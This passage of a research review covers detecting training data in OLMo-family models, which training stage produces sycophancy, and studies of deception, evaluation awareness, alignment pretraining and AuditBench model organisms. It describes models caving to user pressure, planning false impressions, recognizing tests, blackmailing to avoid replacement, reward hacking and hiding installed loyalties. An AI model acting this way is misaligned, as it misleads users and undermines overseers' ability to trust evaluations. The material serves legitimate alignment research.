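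The main obstacle was variation between documents. The effect had a standard deviation of 0.0309 across pairs, so the average was only 0.71 standard deviations. Averaging over pairs reduces this noise. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect with about

((1.64 + 0.84) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.2

pairs, which rounds up to 13. An outsider would not have the exact control, but Ai2's run with a different seed worked almost as well and needed 14 pairs. The checkpoint from before mid-training needed 87.

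These numbers hold only when the documents being compared are well matched. Banaei and colleagues compared StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that had never been inserted into the training data, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. A publisher who suspects that a developer trained on its articles would therefore need comparable articles that the developer could not have used.

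The test identified 52 percent of StackExchange posts but only 5.5 percent of full arXiv papers when each source had its own threshold, although the average effect was similar for both. Among arXiv papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and the test identified 79 percent of papers inserted eight times. The 79 percent figure is rough because it is based on only about 100 pairs.

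#### Forgetting and post-training

At the end of mid-training, documents inserted early had left about as strong a trace as those inserted late. Earlier checkpoints show forgetting that this final comparison misses. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps, the effect peaked at 0.0843 and then fell to 21 percent of that. For those inserted after step 20,000, it peaked at 0.0217 and fell to 82 percent. Both ended near 0.018. Early documents had a stronger effect at first because the learning rate was higher, but the model had more time to forget them.

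Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's place in training did not affect whether Pythia memorized it. This finding calls for caution because similar effects may have canceled out in the finished model, although that study measured recitation and used a different learning-rate schedule. In Hubble, the effects did not cancel out, and texts inserted only early in training were less well memorized at the end.

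Banaei and colleagues also post-trained both models with Ai2's recipe, using the same data, order and seeds. The average effect fell to 70 percent of its earlier value after SFT, rose to 90 percent after DPO and was 89 percent in the final assistant. But the strength of the trace changed considerably from document to document, and the AUC fell to 0.697. So an assistant can still show traces of its earlier training data on average, even when post-training changes which documents show them most clearly.

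#### What the experiment used

| Step | Released material |
|---|---|
| Check that the documents were new | Pretraining and mid-training data |
| Match documents on predictability | Weights from the end of pretraining |
| Start the altered run | The same weights with their optimizer state |
| Keep all other text in its original place | Tokenized mid-training data, seed, settings and data-loading code |
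| Compute each document's gain | Final checkpoint of Ai2's run with the same seed |
| Follow forgetting | Earlier checkpoints of that run |
| Try a reference that an outsider could train | Ai2's run with another seed |
| Repeat post-training on both models | SFT, DPO and RLVR data, code and settings |

The results come from one 1-billion-parameter model and one mid-training stage of 50 billion tokens. Banaei and colleagues could not afford to repeat the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, so they did not measure the effect of a document seen once during pretraining, which could be quite different. They also inserted all the documents in a single run, so they measured the average effect of a document as part of that large insertion. Adding one document alone might have a different effect. Only the basic comparison with the control was planned in advance. The tests on collections, the analysis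 of forgetting and the post-training comparison were exploratory.

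## Sycophancy: which training stage produces it

The common explanation for sycophancy is that annotators prefer answers that agree with or flatter them, and preference training then makes such answers more likely. This combines a claim about people with a claim about a training stage, and either could be true without the other.

### The evidence for blaming preferences

Sharma and colleagues gave the explanation its best-known support in 2023. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of human choices, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They then predicted the human choice from these labels:

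P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ αᵢ φᵢ )

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A shows feature i more strongly, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. αᵢ is the feature's weight. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature shifted an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The tests were demanding because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts.

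The effect on training was less clear. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three forms they measured became less common. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so they concluded that pretraining and SFT probably contribute too.

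Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, also studied human choices, but they judged whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote between models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one.

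Human choices therefore reward flattery to some extent, but how much depends on who is choosing and what they are asked to judge. Researchers also cannot tell from a small bias in the data how much a model learns from it, so they have to compare models before and after the preference stage.

### Three families, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues did this with SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B. The preference stage is DPO in the last two and a variant called APO in SmolLM3. They gave every checkpoint three tests, each of which counts something different as sycophantic:

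- SycEval asks questions about mathematics and medicine, then pushes a wrong answer, with support that ranges from a bare assertion to an invented citation. The score is the share of challenges that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.
- The Perez test presents a user with a biography and an opinion, who asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is the share of clear answers that side with the user, so 50 percent is neutral.
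- ELEPHANT uses requests for advice, statements with questionable assumptions, and Reddit posts whose authors other readers judged to be in the wrong. Another model checks whether each answer validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. Yang and colleagues average four of these measures.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
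| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

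In every comparison, the SFT model scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-trained model. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause, and that sycophancy is mostly present by the end of pretraining and SFT.

### How far the scores support this

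The 92 percent figure, from Tülu 3 on the Perez test, overstates SFT's contribution because the base model already has 78 percent of the preference-trained model's score. SFT adds 12.7 points to the base model's score and DPO adds another 7.2, so DPO's contribution is also substantial.

The same test points to a different stage in each family. In SmolLM3, the score had already reached 96.1 percent after mid-training, and SFT lowered it. In Tülu 3, the largest rise came during SFT. In OLMo 3, it came during RLVR, after the preference stage, when the score rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent, more than half of the total increase since the base model. These results support the view that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy, but they don't support blaming SFT instead.

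SycEval offers weak evidence that sycophancy begins in pretraining, because the base models easily abandoned both correct and wrong answers. OLMo 3's base model went from right to wrong in 78.4 percent of challenges and from wrong to right in 65.7 percent. It may have copied whichever answer appeared last. The prompt for base models also ended with the words "Revised Answer", which implies that the answer should change, while the prompts for later checkpoints used an ordinary chat format.

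ELEPHANT provides the best evidence that SFT produces sycophancy. On the Reddit posts, OLMo 3's base model validated the poster's feelings in 5.1 percent of answers and the SFT model in 74.0 percent. Human replies did so in 6.7 percent. The increase from the base model to the SFT model is far too large to attribute to the incoherent answers that base models often produce.

Yang and colleagues' average excludes two measures that changed substantially at the preference stage. DPO raised indirectness on the Reddit posts from 65.8 to 83.9 percent in OLMo 3 and from 67.2 to 82.8 percent in Tülu 3. It also lowered acceptance of the author's framing by 17.2 points in OLMo 3. If the average included all seven measures, the preference stage would raise Tülu 3's score by 1.5 points instead of lowering it slightly. The overall count would then be five increases out of nine, so the "fewer than half"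 finding depends on which measures are averaged.

Despite its title, the study also cannot rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy, because people did not choose the preferred answers for any of the three model families. Language models chose them for Tülu 3's pairs, SmolLM3 reused many of those pairs, and OLMo 3 used both model judgments and a rule based on which model wrote each answer.

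### Searching the training data for flattery

To search the training data, Yang and colleagues computed their sycophancy direction from 450 opinion questions. For each question p, they subtracted the model's internal activity, a, at the disagreeing answer from its activity at the agreeing one, then averaged the differences:

v = (1/450) · Σ [ a(p, agreeing) − a(p, disagreeing) ]

They then averaged the activity over each training example x and measured how far it pointed in this direction:

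s(x) = ( ā(x) − μ ) · v / ‖v‖

where μ is the average over all the training data they sampled, so an ordinary example scores zero. SFT and preference data scored about the same in SmolLM3. SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But the models trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that most exposure to sycophancy happens during SFT.

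The examples make this hard to accept. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of school math problems about invented people. In a typical one, a farmer named Mr. Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report, and the answer calculates the percentage change without flattering anyone. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named individuals and cheerful words. The direction may therefore partly detect a friendly style or a story about a person.

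They also tested steering, which means adding the direction to a model's internal activity, or subtracting it, to see whether the model's behavior changes. In OLMo 3, at the layer used to score the data, subtracting the direction lowered sycophancy by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but adding it raised sycophancy by less than one point.

Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the stages, because what a model learns from a preference pair depends on the difference between the two answers. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. Only retraining can show whether that difference outweighs a larger number of SFT examples.

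### Retraining the preference stage

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) retrained OLMo 3 7B from its released SFT checkpoint. They measured how often a model gives up a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the user objects. In the official models, the rate rose from 12 percent after SFT to 32 percent after DPO, then stayed about the same through RLVR.

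On Blank and colleagues' test, the SFT model's score is only 38 percent of the DPO model's, compared with 95 percent on SycEval. Both tests count how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. SycEval supplies a specific wrong answer, often with invented evidence, and the SFT model already gives in so often that DPO has less room to raise the score. Blank and colleagues average over 11 challenges, some as bare as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". DPO seems to have made OLMo 3 much more likely to give in to simple displeasure, but only slightly more likely to give in to a false argument.

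In nearly half of OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs, the preferred answer comes from Qwen3-32B, a large model, and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small one. Ettinger and colleagues use this method, called delta learning, because the model can learn from the difference in quality between the two answers even when imitating the better ones no longer helps. In their test on the Think model, further SFT on the preferred answers lowered every benchmark score.

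The large Qwen model is also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give up a correct answer. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only on pairs from these two models, its rate of giving up correct answers reached 35 percent. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

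They then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' rates. One would expect this if DPO pushes a model to resemble the preferred teacher and differ from the rejected one, even in ways that aren't obvious from any single answer. But more capable teachers also tend to be more sycophantic, so the correlation alone doesn't rule out that the trained models are responding to the gap in ability.

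The pairs contain almost nothing that looks like the behavior. Only 4 percent are multi-turn conversations. A user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs, and the assistant doesn't wrongly back down in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also found very little sycophancy in OLMo 3's preference data, using a language model as judge and several detectors of internal activity. These findings are a problem for any attempt to locate the cause by scoring one example at a time, including Yang and colleagues' search.

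DPO does not always have this effect. Tülu 3's official DPO stage slightly lowered the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers, but the rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in the preference data with those of the two Qwen models. The choice of teachers therefore matters more than whether there is a preference stage. This increase does not require a human preference for flattery, though human choices may have shaped the teachers' own training.

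### Persona vectors

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the other half of Yang and colleagues' conclusion, that sycophancy starts before post-training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. The study covered the traits evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

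Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave them stories to continue. One description made a character named Alex desperate to please, and another made him honest. The model then continued sentences about Alex, such as one where a friend asks him whether a business idea is brilliant. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or did not show the intended trait. The persona vector v is the average activity in the remaining sycophantic continuations minus the average in the honest ones.

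To steer a model, they added the vector to the activity h at one layer while the model was writing:

h ← h + c · m · v / ‖v‖

Here m is the typical size of the activity at that layer and c sets the strength. Scaling by m matters because this size varies greatly between early and late checkpoints. The effect of steering is the trait score with the vector minus the score without it. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

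Across 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, the first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, since the method only works on models that can already write coherent text. The humor vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The vectors kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but even early vectors could steer the finished assistant.

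The study repeated the work on Apertus 8B and found usable vectors at its first available checkpoint, 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining. These vectors could also steer the finished assistant, although the earlier ones for evil had almost no effect.

This fits the claim that post-training builds on something the model had already learned. But a model that can write a flatterer's lines does not necessarily flatter its users. Early persona vectors show that the model can represent sycophancy, while the three benchmarks measure how often it is sycophantic.

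The post-training results are harder to reconcile. In OLMo 3, SFT weakened only the impolite vector's effect. DPO weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe it as the stage that suppresses these personas. Yet DPO also raised OLMo 3's average score on all three of Yang and colleagues' tests and nearly tripled the rate at which the model gave up correct answers under simple pressure.

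Both can be true, because the effect of steering is the difference between the scores with and without the vector. Suppose a model's sycophancy score is 20 without the vector and 60 with it, and after DPO the scores are 35 and 60. The effect of steering has fallen from 40 to 25, although the model has become more sycophantic without steering. Alternatively, DPO may have made the model less sensitive to that particular vector without changing how it responds to a displeased user. The unsteered scores at each stage would help distinguish these explanations.

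Preference training does not always weaken the steering effect, either. SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 all went through a preference stage, but when Yang and colleagues steered the finished models at layer 15, sycophancy rose by about 27 points in the first two and by only 7 in OLMo 3. Apertus also showed less suppression overall than OLMo 3.

### An experiment that could decide it

Blank and colleagues changed the preference data and kept the SFT checkpoint fixed. Yang and colleagues did not retrain any model, so nobody has run the matching test of their main claim, which is to change the SFT data and see whether the finished assistant is less sycophantic. The most informative design would vary both stages and train four versions of OLMo 3 7B:

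| | Original preference pairs | Altered preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original SFT data | Y₁₁ | Y₁₀ |
| Altered SFT data | Y₀₁ | Y₀₀ |

Each Y is the sycophancy score of the resulting model. The average effects of the two datasets are

SFT effect = ½ · [ (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) + (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) ]

preference effect = ½ · [ (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀) + (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) ]

The design would also show whether the stages depend on each other. Suppose the original recipe scores 32 percent and the other three versions score between 12 and 14. Changing either dataset would then remove most of the sycophancy, so it would be wrong to call one stage the source.

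For the altered SFT data, researchers could rewrite flattering answers to be candid while keeping their subject, length and accuracy. They would have to choose these answers by their content, because selecting by the sycophancy direction would include many of the mathematics problems. Rewriting also changes style, so they should rewrite the same number of randomly chosen answers for a control run. For the altered preference pairs, they could use teacher models that differ in quality but abandon correct answers about equally often.

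Ai2 has released the parts this requires: the base model's weights, the 2.15 million SFT examples, the preference pairs, the RLVR prompts and the training code. Researchers can check their reproduction against the official run, but they need to train each of the four versions with several seeds to measure how much the scores vary by chance. They should then run RLVR on all four, and on a copy that skips DPO, to see whether the jump in OLMo 3's Perez score depends on the preference stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released stages of Apertus 1.5 8B, where a round of reinforcement learning comes before DPO, so researchers can also use existing models to check whether the order of the stages has an effect.

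OLMo 3's base model has already been trained on many assistant-like conversations before SFT, because its mid-training mix includes Tülu 3's SFT data as plain text. Changing OLMo 3's SFT data would therefore not remove every assistant-like answer from training. To measure the effect of these conversations, researchers would have to rerun the 100 billion tokens of mid-training without them, starting from the end of pretraining. They cannot run the same test on Tülu 3, because its base model's training data is closed.

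Testing the original explanation would take one more set of preference pairs, in which people choose between the same answers to the same prompts. If training on their choices made the model more sycophantic than training on choices matched for quality but not for agreement, human preferences would be a cause in their own right.

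## Deception: data, evaluation awareness and models trained to misbehave

When Olmo 3 gives up a correct answer because the user objects, it may leave the user with a false belief even if it wasn't pursuing any goal. Research on deception covers such cases as well as models that hide a goal from their developers. For small open models, the evidence is strong for the first kind of case and thin for the second.

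### From a false answer to strategic deception

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety, when there is none. The model could produce this same sentence for any of three reasons. It may lack the facts and generate something plausible. It may have seen the negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or the user's false belief may serve an objective the model has, such as keeping the user engaged.

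Showing that an answer is false is easiest, because a researcher only has to compare it with the facts, but a false answer alone could be either deception or error.

A disposition to deceive is a tendency to choose the deceptive option when a situation offers one. Researchers measure it by describing many situations to the model and counting how often it chooses that option. The model may behave differently when it has tools and a long task.

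Showing that a model is strategically deceptive requires evidence about how it arrived at its output. Shi and colleagues look for signs that the model pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance that objective, and chose its output for this reason. The kind of deception that most concerns alignment researchers also depends on the model recognizing its situation. A model that recognizes a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards, which would make the result useless to its developers.

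Benchmarks cover this range unevenly. Of the 50 that Shi and colleagues classified, all test for fabricated statements, nine test for omissions, and only three touch on true statements that mislead. Researchers can look for strategic deception by varying what the model stands to gain, reading its written reasoning, comparing its promises with its later actions, or examining its internal activity.

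### What small open models have shown

Models with 1 to 32 billion parameters often give false answers and have measurable dispositions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, gave models multiple-choice questions in which an AI system can behave well or badly. Deception is only one of the subjects; others include seeking power and resisting changes to one's goals. The post-trained OLMo 2 7B chose the bad option 17 percent of the time, and Olmo 3 7B 15 percent.

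Models of this size can also mislead people when instructed to. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, collected outputs on prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe. Qwen3 8B played a supermarket manager whose boss wanted to blame a store's closure on the safety of the area. In its reasoning, it planned a sympathetic reply that would not mention money. Olmo 3 32B decided to stand by an earlier answer to protect a job candidate's image. In both cases, the model reasoned about creating a false impression to serve a goal, but the goal came from the prompt.

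Neither study shows a model of this size deceiving its evaluators to pursue a goal of its own. Black and colleagues' reward-hacking models, which gave misleading reasoning, come closer, but the KL penalty in their training could have produced that reasoning without any plan to mislead.

This gap underlies the scale objection to studying deception in open suites. Strategic deception may require long plans, tool use, an understanding of what an overseer can see, and the ability to notice a test. If small models lack these abilities, research on them may concern a different and milder problem. Tice and colleagues partly accept this objection, describing their results as measuring propensities because their models can't carry out the complex tasks that a more realistic test would require. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger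 models are better at recognizing tests, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, observe that more capable models appear more aware of their situation.

One reply is that these abilities need not all appear together. A 7-billion-parameter model may represent the difference between a test and a real conversation long before any model can exploit that difference, and researchers can study how the representation forms. This assumes that each ability works in much the same way once a larger model combines it with the others.

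Another reply is that a suite with many sizes is well suited to studying an ability that grows steadily with size, because researchers can measure the trend and extrapolate. But the models need to share a training recipe, since differences in training can evidently outweigh differences in size. Heidari and colleagues compared six models from four families, and the largest, Nemotron 49B, showed signs of suspecting a test in only 0.17 percent of its outputs, compared with 6.1 percent for Olmo 3 32B.

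The objection also applies more strongly to some results than to others. A safety measure's success on a small model is little evidence that it would work on a model able to get around it. But if a certain kind of training text makes a small model choose worse actions, developers can test whether it has the same effect on a larger one, as OpenAI has done with the data from Tice and colleagues' experiment.

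### Four models with different reading about AI

Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people and technical papers about how a model might deceive its trainers. The "self-fulfilling misalignment" hypothesis is that a model learns from this text how AI systems behave, then behaves the same way when a prompt identifies it as an AI system.

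Tice and colleagues tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each with 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of mid-training. The main difference between them was the text about AI:

- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist flagged text about AI and about sinister non-human minds. It caught 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, which the team replaced with more of the remaining text.
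- The negative model read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems choose harmful actions, amounting to about 1 percent of its training tokens.
- The positive model read the unfiltered text plus the same amount of synthetic text in which AI systems face similar choices and act well.

The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from material on AI safety. In one, the model being tested is designing its successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification, or make it appear faithful while being loyal to the tested model's own values. The bad option in each question offers something useful for many goals, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. Tice and colleagues asked each question in eight formats, half of them with the options reversed.

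They wrote the synthetic documents from 2,671 of these questions, which came from articles and similar sources. They held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, and wrote no documents for them. The table shows the share of bad choices before and after post-training.

| Model | Article questions, base | Held-out questions, base | Article questions, post-trained | Held-out questions, post-trained |
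|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Negative | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Positive | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect. They reduced bad choices much more than filtering did, possibly because the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about an AI system facing such a choice. The negative documents raised the rate of bad choices by 6 points on the article questions and made almost no difference on the held-out ones, so they provide the weakest support for the hypothesis.

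The effect of filtering is also less certain than it appears in the table. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to pick an option because of its position. When each question is asked with the options in both orders, a model that picks by position chooses badly half the time, which pulls its average towards 50 percent. For example, a model that would choose badly 30 percent of the time on content alone, but picks by position on half the questions, would average 40 percent. Part of the difference between the unfiltered and filtered models could therefore come from position bias rather than values.

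#### After post-training

All four models then went through SFT and DPO with data from Olmo 3's recipe. The positive model kept most of its advantage, although its rate of bad choices rose slightly. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because Olmo 3's safety data is about harmful requests from users, whereas their documents are about AI systems that escape control.

Surprisingly, the negative model, which had the worst base score, made fewer bad choices after post-training than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. Its rate of bad choices had already fallen substantially in the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, although the proportion of negative documents in its training data had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their setup that would explain this. They point to other research in which early exposure to undesirable text made the behavior easier to remove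 in later training, perhaps because the model had learned to represent it more clearly.

This happened only when the negative text ran through all of pretraining. When Tice and colleagues added it only during mid-training, the model's rate was 67.2 percent before post-training and 44.6 percent after, well above the unfiltered model's 34.9 percent. When they added it in a final billion tokens of training, the rates were 73.5 and 45.7 percent. But the late versions also had about a tenth as much negative text, so either the timing or the amount could explain the difference.

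Each version was trained only once. The reported errors reflect only variation across the eight question formats, and the models with synthetic text throughout pretraining were also trained on their data in a different order from the unfiltered model. Chance differences between runs might explain an 8-point gap, such as the one between the post-trained negative and unfiltered models, but they are much less likely to explain the 36-point gap between the positive and unfiltered base models. Repeating the four runs with two more seeds each would cost roughly $280,000, at about $35,000 per model.

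A standard training recipe can reach a score similar to the positive model's without the documents. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the positive model chose badly on 9.3 percent of the article questions and OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary model, on 7.7 percent. OLMo 2 had much more training overall, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the documents.

### Were the documents too close to the test?

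For each article question, the positive model's data included an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI system faced a similar situation and chose well. A low rate of bad choices on those questions could therefore mean that the model had learned the answers. The held-out questions are the main check against this, and the positive model did even better on them.

They rule out memorized answers to particular questions, but not learning that applies only to questions of this kind. The same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on related subjects. A model trained on millions of tokens about AI systems refusing to deceive or seize power could therefore pick the approved option in a new question without acting differently elsewhere.

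Other results from Tice and colleagues support this suspicion. They also tried mid-training on stories that were less similar to the test, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and these improved the scores much less than the targeted documents did. They acknowledge that similarity to the test may be the main reason for the difference. They also suggest that it could arise because many of the stories' tokens go to plot and scenery, or because a model of this size cannot generalize from everyday kindness to a decision about its own shutdown.

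OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the documents on a larger model and in more varied ways. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on about 340 million tokens of the positive documents, one on the same number of tokens of the negative documents, and one on neither. It then trained all three with SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

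On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps and far fewer bad choices overall. How long the effect lasts is unclear. According to the summary, effects close to the documents tend to disappear after reasoning training, but the section on the questions reports a clear difference between the runs.

The order did not hold on tests that looked less like the documents. In conversations, both versions with added documents did as well as the baseline or better, and usually about as well as each other. The positive version did better in a scenario where a model could blackmail someone to avoid replacement, and the negative version did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, such as impossible coding problems that tempt it to cheat, the three averages did not differ significantly.

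OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment a more prominent subject for the model, giving reinforcement learning more to build on. That would also fit the fall in the negative 6.9-billion-parameter model. This mechanism differs from self-fulfilling misalignment, in which the content of the stories should matter.

The rerun does not isolate the effect of scale, because OpenAI also used less text, added it only after pretraining, and gave the models a different kind of post-training. Together, the two studies still provide good evidence that these documents change how models answer questions like those in the test, but only weak evidence that they change the models' behavior in general.

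Other documents may work better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models, just before alignment training, on synthetic discussions of their own specification, the document that sets out how they should behave. They report substantially less misbehavior when the models acted as agents. Two models with the same alignment training could also end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. The documents shaped what the models learned from later alignment training, a stage OpenAI had deliberately left out.

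### Evaluation awareness across Olmo 3's stages

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. They studied evaluation awareness at four stages of Olmo 3 (the base model, SFT, DPO and the final Think model) in both sizes.

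The researchers first looked for evaluation awareness in the models' internal activity, using much the same method that Yang and colleagues used for sycophancy. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts taken from earlier research. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they presented the model as dealing with a real user or an evaluator. At the best layer, the direction separated MASK prompts from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models. In Olmo 3, the separation was already present in the base models, increased with SFT, and changed little afterwards. MASK prompts also differ from real conversations in topic, style and length, which may account for some of the separation.

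Next they looked at what the models wrote. Each checkpoint produced three outputs for each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged twice, with different instructions, whether the text showed awareness of being tested. The strict instructions defined every score on a scale from 0 to 3, counted only reasoning tied to evaluation or observation, and required the lower score in case of doubt. The loose instructions asked for a number from 0 to 100 and defined only the two ends. The table shows how often each version gave a score above zero.

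| Stage | 7B, strict | 7B, loose | 32B, strict | 32B, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 66.8% | 3.4% | 63.9% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 56.7% |
| Think | 3.2% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 59.8% |

The judges' results all show the biggest rise at SFT but differ on almost everything else, although according to the main text the choice of scale makes little difference to the findings. For example, suppose the onset of evaluation awareness is defined as the first stage where more than 5 percent of outputs show it. With the strict judge, the 32B model passes that threshold only at the Think stage, and the 7B model never does. With the loose judge, both base models are already above it.

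A third definition, which counts only explicit awareness (a strict score of 2 or 3), reverses the trend. The rate falls from 0.53 percent in the 32B base model (about 16 of 3,000 outputs) to 0.07 percent after SFT (about 2 of 3,000).

Heidari and colleagues read some of the disputed outputs to find out why the judges disagreed. Of 80 that the loose judge scored at 75 or more and the strict judge scored at zero, only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation. In most, the model was reasoning about the role it had to play, as in the supermarket manager example. The strict judge is therefore much more credible on these outputs, although nobody compared its scores with human ratings, and its cautious instructions may cause it to miss some real cases.

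The count could also differ between stages because the Think model wrote out its reasoning before answering, while the base model answered directly and so had less opportunity to remark on a test. A fairer comparison would also count remarks per thousand tokens.

The internal measure is inconclusive because it hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. But adding the evaluation direction to the activations of Olmo 3 7B Think made it mention tests more, raising its average strict score by about 0.7, so the direction can influence what the model writes.

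These results don't show that the models behave better because they suspect a test. The strict judge's top score required a model to change its answer for that reason, and no Olmo 3 checkpoint received that score in more than 0.4 percent of outputs. A stage-by-stage study of these models can trace an ingredient of strategic deception even if it doesn't find strategic deception.

To pinpoint when the change happens, researchers need checkpoints from within SFT. For *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a release on Hugging Face, cbai-eval-awareness reran the first 100 steps of the 32B Think model's SFT with Ai2's data in the original order and saved the weights every 25 steps. An open recipe lets researchers create checkpoints that the developer didn't save.

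### Models trained to misbehave

If small models don't deceive strategically on their own, researchers can train them to do something similar. An engineered model organism is a model trained to show an unwanted behavior so that others can study it. The term comes from biology, where a model organism is a species, such as the mouse, that researchers study to learn about other species.

Researchers train a model organism to misbehave in a way they choose in advance, whereas they train the models in a reference suite with a general recipe and study whatever behavior results. Because the behavior is known, model organisms are useful for testing detection methods. An organism with a secret loyalty shows that training can install one, and perhaps that a certain tool can find it. But because the loyalty was installed deliberately, it is not evidence that ordinary training would produce one, and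 it can't show at which stage one would appear.

*AuditBench* is the largest shared collection of hidden behaviors described here. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They also released versions of Qwen3 14B. Half of the 56 Llama models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from synthetic documents describing it. Many of them admitted the behavior when asked, so the team then trained them not to, using one of two methods.

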